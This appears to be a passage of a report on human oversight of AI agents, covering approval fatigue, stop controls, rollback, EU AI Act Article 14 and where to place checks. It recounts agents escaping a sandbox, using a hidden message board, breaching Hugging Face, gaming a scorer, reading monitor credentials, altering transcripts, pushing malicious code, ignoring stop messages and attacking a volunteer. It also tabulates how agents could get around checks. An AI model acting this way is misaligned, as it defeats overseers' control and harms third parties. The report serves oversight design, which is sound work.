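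People did much better in an independent study with a different design, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of the agent's 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group blocked 59.6 percent of those.

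Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 percent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the prompts gave a reason to refuse. The actions also differed in how objectionable they were. In this group, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome, but only 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was away.

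Reviewing finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden defect. The programmers had been told that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. For 79 percent of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when they have missed a defect.

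### Approvals in real use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but the rate alone doesn't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one action in 1,000 were harmful. Users reject plans much more often, 39 percent of the time, which suggests that they do read some requests, but this doesn't measure how well they detect danger.

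Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allow any command and another 43 percent who allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

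*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

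In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of manual sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested. The comparison used only accounts that had agreed to share data.

Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. Users who follow this advice will do more of their riskiest work under manual approval, which could raise the rate of serious harm there even if auto mode were no safer. The two groups may also differ in skill and caution.

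The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the percentages would be 6.3 for manual and 2.4 for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes from AI agents on GitHub during seven months of 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

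Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the data best, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of their code and comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found signs of habituation in code reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments.

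### From Bainbridge to AI agents

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator with the rare, difficult part, but the routine work is what keeps operators skilled and aware of what the system is doing. Better automation therefore leaves them less prepared for when it fails.

Researchers later identified several ways this happens. In automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In complacency, they monitor a system less because it has been reliable. Attention also declines during long periods of watching, and people respond less to an alarm after many false ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an approval prompt on every action is a false alarm 999 times out of 1,000. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people typically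 rely too much on a system without intending to, which fits the confident mistakes of Dissanayake's programmers.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It argues that users have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Plans, tool calls and results arrive faster than anyone can properly review them, so users take shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations or code that passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill they need to judge it. Developers may then train the next model on users' approvals, which rewards output that tired reviewers let through.

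The argument combines loss of attention over a session with loss of skill over months or years. Anthropic's trial supports only the first. Evidence for skill loss comes mostly from other kinds of work. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

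Dissanayake and colleagues offer mixed evidence on whether using AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. In their study of 36 people, beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, so losing programming skill would probably make reviewers worse. But participants who often used AI agents did neither better nor worse than the others. If agents quickly eroded these skills, the frequent users should have found fewer defects, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

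One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is still unfolding. This difference makes agents harder to supervise, but people may still be able to learn to do it.

### What a reviewer needs besides attention

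An attentive and skilled person can still fail to oversee an agent well if its interface or the organisation doesn't give them what they need. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) name four conditions for effective oversight. A person needs to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that developers tend to supply pause buttons and approval prompts while neglecting knowledge and observation, which a person needs in order to know when to use those controls.

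Passi and Singh spent time in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

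Reviewing the steps takes time. In another example from the report, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

An employee who approves an agent's action without enough information to judge it may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An approval log can contribute to this because it records that the employee agreed to the action but not whether the prompt gave them that information.

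Information can also fail to reach the person with the authority to act. Weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security staff found that the agents were using a shared service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. When heavy agent activity later disrupted the service, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They fixed the weakness they had found, and the evaluations resumed. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that more reviewers would not have solved this problem unless someone combined their findings and had the authority to keep the work stopped.

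### A harmful contribution that people stopped

People have also stopped agents from causing serious harm. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and pressed the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

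Reuters (2026) identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his résumé. After he posted a warning, the agent publicly disputed it with detailed arguments. Demir thought the agent was human and began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons."

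Demir's situation was very different from that of someone answering a fiftieth approval prompt. He had chosen to examine the code, could inspect it directly and had time to get a second opinion. AISI adds that a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. The project's rules also helped by preventing the change from taking effect until the maintainer accepted it.

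Still, nobody had assigned Demir to check that project, and a single success doesn't show how often similar attempts go unnoticed. AISI wrote that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. The unsanctioned behaviour began on July 25, but AISI's own staff discovered it only on July 28, when automated security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They then read the agent's activity, recognised the malicious contribution and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

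### Measures that researchers have tested

Cutting the number of prompts, the most obvious remedy for fatigue, did not help in Yan's study. For a second group of 44 participants, a model approved eight routine actions, and the participants reviewed the other ten, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9 percent of those seven, no better than the group that answered all 18 prompts. Fewer prompts may still help in long sessions, since the drop in Anthropic's trial appeared after 50 or more prompts, but Yan's sessions were too short to test this.

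Users were less well protected when they could set rules in advance. A third group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. After statistical adjustment, their rate of blocking excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided everything case by case. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the participants who were randomly assigned. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

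Better displays of agents' traces have had limited success. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tried presenting a trace as a flowchart, with citations, or as a summary of the task's requirements, then combined the lessons in one interface. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the new interface raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, which could be harmful if confident reviewers check less.

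A visible failure makes people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. In Dissanayake's study, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after an obvious failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Feedback looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed each participant how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. However, everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the gain.

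### Proposals that still need testing

Users push back on plans more than on individual actions, but nobody has shown that they catch more harmful actions by reviewing plans. An agent may also depart from an approved plan when it encounters an error. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Plan approval therefore needs a separate check for departures from the plan.

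Reviewers could also use evidence other than the agent's own account, which Passi and Singh consider a poor basis for an audit. A researcher in the laboratory they visited plots the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the lines don't, something is wrong with the data, whatever the agent reports. The plot takes seconds to read, but smaller errors may not show up in it. If every label is off by one video frame, for example, the plot still looks plausible.

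The equivalent for an approval prompt would be facts from the affected system, such as whether a database is in production and when someone last backed it up. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making the consequences and reversibility of an action clearer. It also suggests letting users rule out a whole approach, so that they don't have to refuse each variation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approvals that consider the combined effect of a series of actions. The prompt still has to describe the action that will run, and the paper cites work showing that this can differ from the one the user approved.

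Planted test cases would measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's trial used a similar technique and shows that it can be done safely. But a few cases can't measure one person's performance precisely. If a reviewer catches five out of ten, their true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. The results are therefore more useful for comparing teams or prompt designs than for grading individuals. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

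Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals by the same person. Mitchell and colleagues add compulsory breaks and shifts, and recommend that reviewers not benefit personally from approving the work. None of these studies tested whether a break or a change of task restores attention. Rotation could also make reviews worse if the replacement knows less about the system, given how much skill mattered in Dissanayake's study.

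Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to do some of the underlying work regularly without AI to preserve that skill. The colonoscopy results make it plausible that this would work, but a direct test would have to follow reviewers for months and compare those who practise with those who don't.

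## How a person stops an agent and undoes its work

A person who recognises a harmful action still needs a way to stop it, and perhaps to repair what the agent has already done. Human override takes six main forms:

| Form of override | What enforces it | What continues afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one action | The runtime, which does not execute it | The agent, which may try another route |
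| Correcting the agent with a new instruction | Nothing outside the model | The run, including any action already under way |
| Pausing a run | The runtime, which stops calling the model and executing its requests | Commands already launched, scheduled jobs and perhaps other agents |
| Withdrawing credentials | The service that issued them, which rejects new requests | The agent, with whatever else it can reach |
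| Shutting down one agent or all of them | The runtime or the operating system, which ends the processes | Jobs on other machines and anything set to restart |
| Reversing completed work | The system that the agent changed | Effects outside that system, and the agent itself if nobody has stopped it |

A serious incident usually calls for several of these measures. At PocketOS, cancelling the API token would have prevented a second deletion but would not have restored the database. Restoring the database while the agent still had the token could have let it delete the data again. A sensible order is therefore to stop the agent, withdraw its credentials, and then repair the damage.

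### Stop messages that failed

Summer Yue works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In February 2026, she connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act without her approval. The real inbox was so large that the runtime replaced older material with a summary. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

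Willison's *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (2026) describes Yue's screenshot of her conversation with the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that," "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW." The agent kept issuing commands to delete mail, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

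The messages probably failed because the runtime passed them to the model as ordinary text. The next day's version added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that make the runtime itself abort a run, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026).

A stop request sent as text is unreliable. The model cannot receive it until the current action finishes and the runtime calls the model again. Because the rest of the long prompt is mostly about finishing the job, the model may then misread the request or give it too little weight. A later summary can also drop the request, as happened with Yue's original instruction. A stop enforced by the runtime avoids these problems because the runtime makes no further model calls and executes no further actions.

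The exact wording still matters in OpenClaw. Its *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists 20 English phrases that trigger an abort, but only when the phrase is the whole message. "Please stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so it would presumably go to the model. By default, the model receives such a message at its next step. Under two of the other settings, the message waits until the run has ended, which is too late to stop it. A button would spare a frightened user from guessing the right phrase, but it has to work from wherever the user is, and Yue had only her phone.

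*Override & Escalation*, an anonymous guide for software engineers, shows a simple way to enforce a stop. An operator sets a flag in a shared database, and the runtime checks for the flag before every step and ends the run if it is there. The guide gives a response time of under a second, but this holds only when steps are short, because the runtime does not check during a step. The sample code also deletes the flag after an hour. If an operator sets it ten minutes into a two-hour command, the flag will be gone when the command finishes, and the agent will continue.

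### What a stop can leave running

A stop that takes effect between steps does not interrupt the step already under way. The operating system can kill a command running on the agent's own machine, although this may leave a file half written. The runtime cannot call back a request that another company's server has accepted. If the connection closes before the server replies, it is unclear whether the action took place, so someone has to check before trying again, or a customer could get the same refund twice.

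Commands the agent started in the background may also keep running after a person stops the agent. To end one in OpenClaw, the user has to ask the agent to kill it, so this stop also depends on the model.

Scheduled tasks can outlast a shutdown. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs them only while the computer is awake and the app is open. Willison noted in February that Cowork automatically runs a missed task once the computer wakes or the app reopens. Closing a laptop therefore only postpones the task, and the user has to delete the schedule to cancel it.

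An agent that starts other agents needs a stop command that reaches all of them. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* describes commands that differ in which agents they stop. Typing "/stop" in the chat ends the first agent's current work, clears the queue, and cancels the agents it started, along with any that those agents started. One command that programs use to abort a session leaves the other agents running unless the program specifies a particular run. The other agents also keep running if the first agent finishes or times out.

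A restart may stop an agent only temporarily. OpenClaw saves the state of agents that a restart interrupts, and they can resume afterwards if the person who started them still has permission. An agent that someone explicitly stopped stays stopped. OpenClaw also reports how many agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. This matters because a general message such as "stopped" could hide an agent that is still working.

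When no user is present to stop an agent, it has to stop by default. One option is to give the agent credentials that expire after an hour unless a person or a monitor renews them. Even an agent that has escaped its runtime would then lose access, unless it had found another credential, as the PocketOS agent did.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

If *A* agents each take one action every *t* seconds, and a stop takes *d* seconds to arrive, the number of actions in the meantime is:

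*N* = *A* × *d* / *t*

An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 180 actions during a 30-minute delay, which is OpenAI's target just for issuing an alert. A thousand such agents take 180,000. In OpenAI's September incident, up to 168 minutes passed between the agent's first contact with the outside chatbot and the stop, enough time for about 1,000 actions at the same rate.

The table compares a human response, an automatic pause after one minute, and a check before each action. It assumes that every action is harmful once an agent goes wrong, and that the check misses 17 percent of harmful actions, as auto mode did in Anthropic's first test.

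| Safeguard | Harmful actions per agent | Across 1,000 agents | If the first action does all the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stops the agent after 30 minutes | 180 | 180,000 | Too late |
| Automatic pause after 1 minute | 6 | 6,000 | Too late |
| Check before each action, then a person after 30 minutes | About 31 | 30,600 | 83% chance of blocking it |
| Check before each action, then an automatic pause after 1 minute | About 1 | 1,020 | 83% chance of blocking it |

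A quick pause prevents more harm than an imperfect check when the harm builds up over many actions, but only the check can help when a single request causes the whole loss, as at PocketOS. The figures for the check assume that it judges each action independently, but if an agent repeats an action that the check wrongly approved, most of the repeats may get through.

The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm. One command in Yue's screenshot was meant to delete every email older than February 15 except those on a list to keep.

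A person overseeing many agents also needs one control that stops them all. If an operator has to stop 1,000 agents one at a time and each stop takes five seconds, the last agent stops after 83 minutes. If each agent acts once every ten seconds, together they take about 250,000 more actions in that time.

### Checkpoints, staged changes and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to, such as a database backup or an earlier version of some code. Restoring one also erases every legitimate change made since, which is why PocketOS had to rebuild three months of bookings. *Override & Escalation* recommends saving the agent's own state after each step so that an operator can resume the run. Restoring that state resets the agent's record of its work but does not recover files the agent deleted.

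In a staged change, the agent prepares the change and the system holds it for a while before it takes effect. During that time, a person can cancel it with almost no disruption. Tether does this by running a command on a temporary copy of the file system, and Railway similarly delays deletions for 48 hours. Holding changes also delays legitimate work.

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a systematic version in which each step of a long job has a matching step that offsets it. If the job fails, the system runs the offsetting steps for the completed work in reverse order.

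Suppose an agent refunds $400 to a customer who was owed $40. The best remedy depends on when someone notices:

1. If the company holds refunds until the evening, an employee can cancel this one and issue the right amount.
2. If the money has gone out, restoring the company's database would be a mistake. It would erase the record of the refund and other customers' recent orders, but the customer would still have the money.
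3. The company needs a compensating action instead, such as a request for the customer to return $360. It should keep the record of the original refund and link the correction to it.
4. The correction can fail. The customer may have spent the money or may dispute the request, and the company may not have the right to charge their card without asking.

An agent should not issue such corrections on its own, because a mistaken $360 charge could do more harm than the original refund. Giving each correction a unique identifier lets the payment company reject duplicates if the agent or an employee sends the same correction twice.

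Some of an agent's effects are irreversible. Replacing a leaked password makes the stolen copy useless, but a company cannot make a leaked medical record private again. OpenAI could not take back the method that its agent had published in the NanoGPT contest. In February, an OpenClaw agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. It later posted an apology, but people had already read the attack. Willison mentions doubts about how independently the agent acted.

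Other people's decisions can also make a reversal impossible. In August, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had found it could cancel strangers' reservations on a gym's booking site. The agent tested this on the first person on a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third. The gym could have restored the canceled spot if it had noticed at once, but not after the class.

### A safe state to fall back to

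Stopping an agent is not always safe. An agent cannot safely halt halfway through moving a company's orders to a new database, just as a pilot cannot safely switch off an aircraft's controls in midair.

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex design for control systems whose best-performing controller is too complex for anyone to fully verify. That controller does the normal work. A simpler one performs worse, but engineers can show that it keeps the system safe if it takes over while the system is within a known range of conditions. A separate decision module watches the system and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that range.

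For example, suppose that a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and that its simple controller can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

*v*² / 2*a* = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car covers 3 metres between checks. The module therefore has to switch to the simple controller while an obstacle is at least 78 metres away. If it switches at 70 metres, even a simple controller that works perfectly would be too late.

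For an agent, the simple controller would have to be a short, fixed program, because nobody could verify a second language model either. The right program depends on the job. For an email-writing agent, it could leave every draft unsent. For a payments agent, it could hold new transfers, let confirmed ones settle and give a person a list of those whose outcome is unknown. For the half-finished database move, it would be a tested script that returns all the orders to the old database.

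For an agent, the equivalent of braking distance is whether the fallback could still recover after the agent's next action. A script can restore a volume deleted under Railway's 48-hour delay, but an immediate erasure with no other copy can't be undone, so it needs a check beforehand.

The analogy to cars is limited because no equation predicts how a company's systems will behave the way physics predicts braking distance, and employees and other programs are changing those systems while the agent works. Engineers would have to test what each fallback can recover from. That seems feasible for a few well-understood jobs, such as refunds or database moves, but not for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

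### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require a stop control for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, credit and policing, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

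- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for the regulated products in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, if such a system is intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design stays the same.

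An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside the high-risk category. Article 14 does not define a safe state for high-risk agents, so their developers have to work out what one would be for each job. Its wording on reversal also suits recommendations, which a person can ignore, better than actions that can't be undone. The most natural way to give a person real power over such an action is to hold it until they decide.

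*Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a forum post that promotes an open-source monitoring tool, argues that effective oversight of agents requires a recorded decision to allow, deny or refer every consequential action. One commenter, Remy Wehrung, replied that a company should first justify why it gave an agent its permissions, and that checking everything could become a system of permanent prior authorisation. The post acknowledges that the EU AI Act prescribes no technical design. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so it seems to allow lighter checks on minor actions.

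### Who has to act on an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation that uses a high-risk system will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that if using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

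Most companies with agents will have to settle these responsibilities themselves. The authority to stop an agent should be broad, because a mistaken pause usually only delays the work. The person on call should be able to pause any run without asking a manager, and users should be able to stop their own. The company also needs to know whom to contact at outside services, since only they can cancel certain requests or restore certain data. For example, Crane needed Railway to recover his database, even though he could have closed Cursor himself.

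The authority to restart an agent should be narrower than the authority to stop one. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI resumed its evaluations, which let the agents set up their message board again. Singh compares this decision with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which each decision to accept a technical problem made the next problem easier to accept. He recommends that a safety team review the findings of research and security staff before work resumes. The team could withhold approval and would have to record its reasons. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop an evaluation and who can authorise restarting it.

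A stop procedure can fail without anyone noticing, for example because a credential has changed or the person on call has left the company. Article 14 sets no schedule for testing the procedure. If a procedure breaks at a random time and only a rehearsal would reveal the fault, rehearsing every 90 days leaves it broken for 45 days on average, while rehearsing every 30 days reduces the average to 15. Monthly rehearsals seem reasonable for agents that can move money or delete live data, and quarterly ones for less risky agents. A company should also rehearse before it first deploys an agent and after any change to the runtime, the tools or the credentials.

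A useful rehearsal measures how many actions the agents take after someone orders them to stop. It also checks whether any background commands, scheduled jobs or other agents are still running, and restores data from a real backup. The test run should be as long and busy as real work, since the agent followed Yue's instruction for weeks in a small test inbox but failed to follow it in a large one.

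## Building checks into the runtime or adding them afterwards

A stop control has to run somewhere, and so does a policy check or a monitor. Its location determines which actions it can affect and whether the agent can interfere with it. There are five main places to put a check, shown here for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices:

| Location | Example | When it acts | How an agent could get around it |
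|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model learns not to take account numbers from emails | As the model chooses an action | By choosing differently, since nothing outside the model enforces the lesson |
| The agent's own code | A function compares the payee with an approved list | Before the payment | By editing the function or the list |
| The runtime, outside the agent's authority | A process under another account makes the same comparison | Before the payment | By paying through a route the runtime does not control |
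| A separate gateway | A program on another machine holds the bank credential and forwards approved payments | Before the payment | By finding another credential |
| Later review of logs | An auditor compares bank records with invoices the next day | After the payment | By altering the logs, if it can write to them |

A check could be called "built in" if it is in the agent's training, its code or the runtime, but these offer very different protection. A built-in check can be outside the agent's control. An operating system's file permissions are part of the system a program runs on, yet an ordinary program can't change them. A runtime can protect its checks similarly by running them under a separate account whose files the agent can't write to.

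Buying a check from another company does not guarantee this protection. If the agent can edit the check's settings or end its process, the agent controls the check. In the two cases Kovacs reported, OpenAI's coding agents had enough control to weaken OpenAI's monitoring.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had removed the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to see what the models could do without them. According to OpenAI's technical report, the runs also lacked the standing instructions and the Auto-review used in its products. OpenAI relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

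There had been warning signs for two months:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training runs left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both, but the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | Agents working on ExploitGym triggered a security alert | On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
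| July 4–5 | Heavy activity made the service unavailable, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board, left their sandbox and reached the internet | None at the time |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None at the time |
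| July 19–20 | Unusual account activity triggered another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the runs and connected them to the break-in |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

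The agents' main goal was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating but expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

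OpenAI ran its monitors on most internal coding work and many training runs, but not on these evaluations. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that evaluations run on a separate system without monitoring by default. Someone therefore has to recognise the danger before turning the monitor on, and Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated the model.

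The lack of monitoring explains only part of the failure. Security tools alerted staff on June 27 and July 5, and people investigated both times. Another monitor would have produced another alert, but somebody would still have had to stop the runs. OpenAI says it is building a system that ends an evaluation automatically if the staff it pages don't respond quickly.

The agents could also read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the security monitoring tool that was supposed to detect them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios does not report that they used those credentials. METR found that agents had altered parts of some transcripts, but OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. If OpenAI is right, this is probably because the agents could not access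 those logs.

### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI argues in its technical report that the safeguards in its products would have detected the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) goes further and says they would have prevented it. The evidence is better for detection than for prevention.

OpenAI's classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym requires working attacks, so the classifiers would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, and using them to prevent the break-in would have meant blocking the evaluation itself.

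OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks the systems around it. In preliminary experiments, models using Codex's standing instructions and runtime did so at less than 1 percent of the rate seen with the simpler instructions used in research. Even this reduction may not be enough when agents share what they find. One percent of the 700 attackers would be seven agents, and in July, a credential that one agent posted was available to all the others.

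Auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested when OpenAI ran it on records of the incident. A replay can't show what these unusually persistent agents would have done after a denial. In a live product, Auto-review would also have received only the actions that the sandbox did not already allow.

OpenAI's estimate that its current monitor would have raised the alarm before the break-in also relies on hindsight. METR did not check any of these claims, which were outside the scope of its investigation.

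The incident is poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would break out of its sandbox. OpenAI had told these agents to develop attacks, removed their safeguards, given them some tasks that may be impossible, and let some of them reason for far longer than its products allow. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, was less involved, but its agents still copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

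OpenAI had a monitor that could probably have detected the attack, but had attached it to only some of its systems. Any company can have the same gap if, for example, it monitors the coding agent on its main platform while an employee runs the same model from a script on a laptop. If companies monitored every run by default and required someone to justify each exception, they would not need to predict which model is dangerous.

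### Which arguments favour the runtime

The main reason to check actions during a run is to stop harmful ones before they execute. Once the PocketOS agent had sent its request, no review of the logs could have stopped the deletion. Early checks can also help an agent finish its task, as they did for the airline agent that Reddy and colleagues tested. But a gateway also checks actions before they execute, so the danger of irreversible harm isn't a reason to put the check in the runtime rather than in a gateway.

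The runtime has a clearer advantage when a decision depends on what happened earlier in the run. It has the user's messages and the source of each account number, while a gateway receives only what the runtime forwards. If the run is reviewed the next day, an employee may have changed a record the agent relied on, and the user may have forgotten what they approved. A good trace preserves much of this information, but a later reviewer can't ask the user a question before the agent acts.

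Some facts become available only after the run. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service, and on July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in. This match, which no check inside a single run could have found, was strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

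Another argument for the runtime is that it can cover every route to a tool, but in practice some actions escape its checks.

### What guardscope measured

In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight designs for controlling them, ranging from no control at all to a control in the operating system's kernel. They worked out which routes each design should check, then tested the designs with their tool, guardscope:

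1. They replayed 15 fixed actions through a real agent runtime, without a model, so that every design received the same actions.
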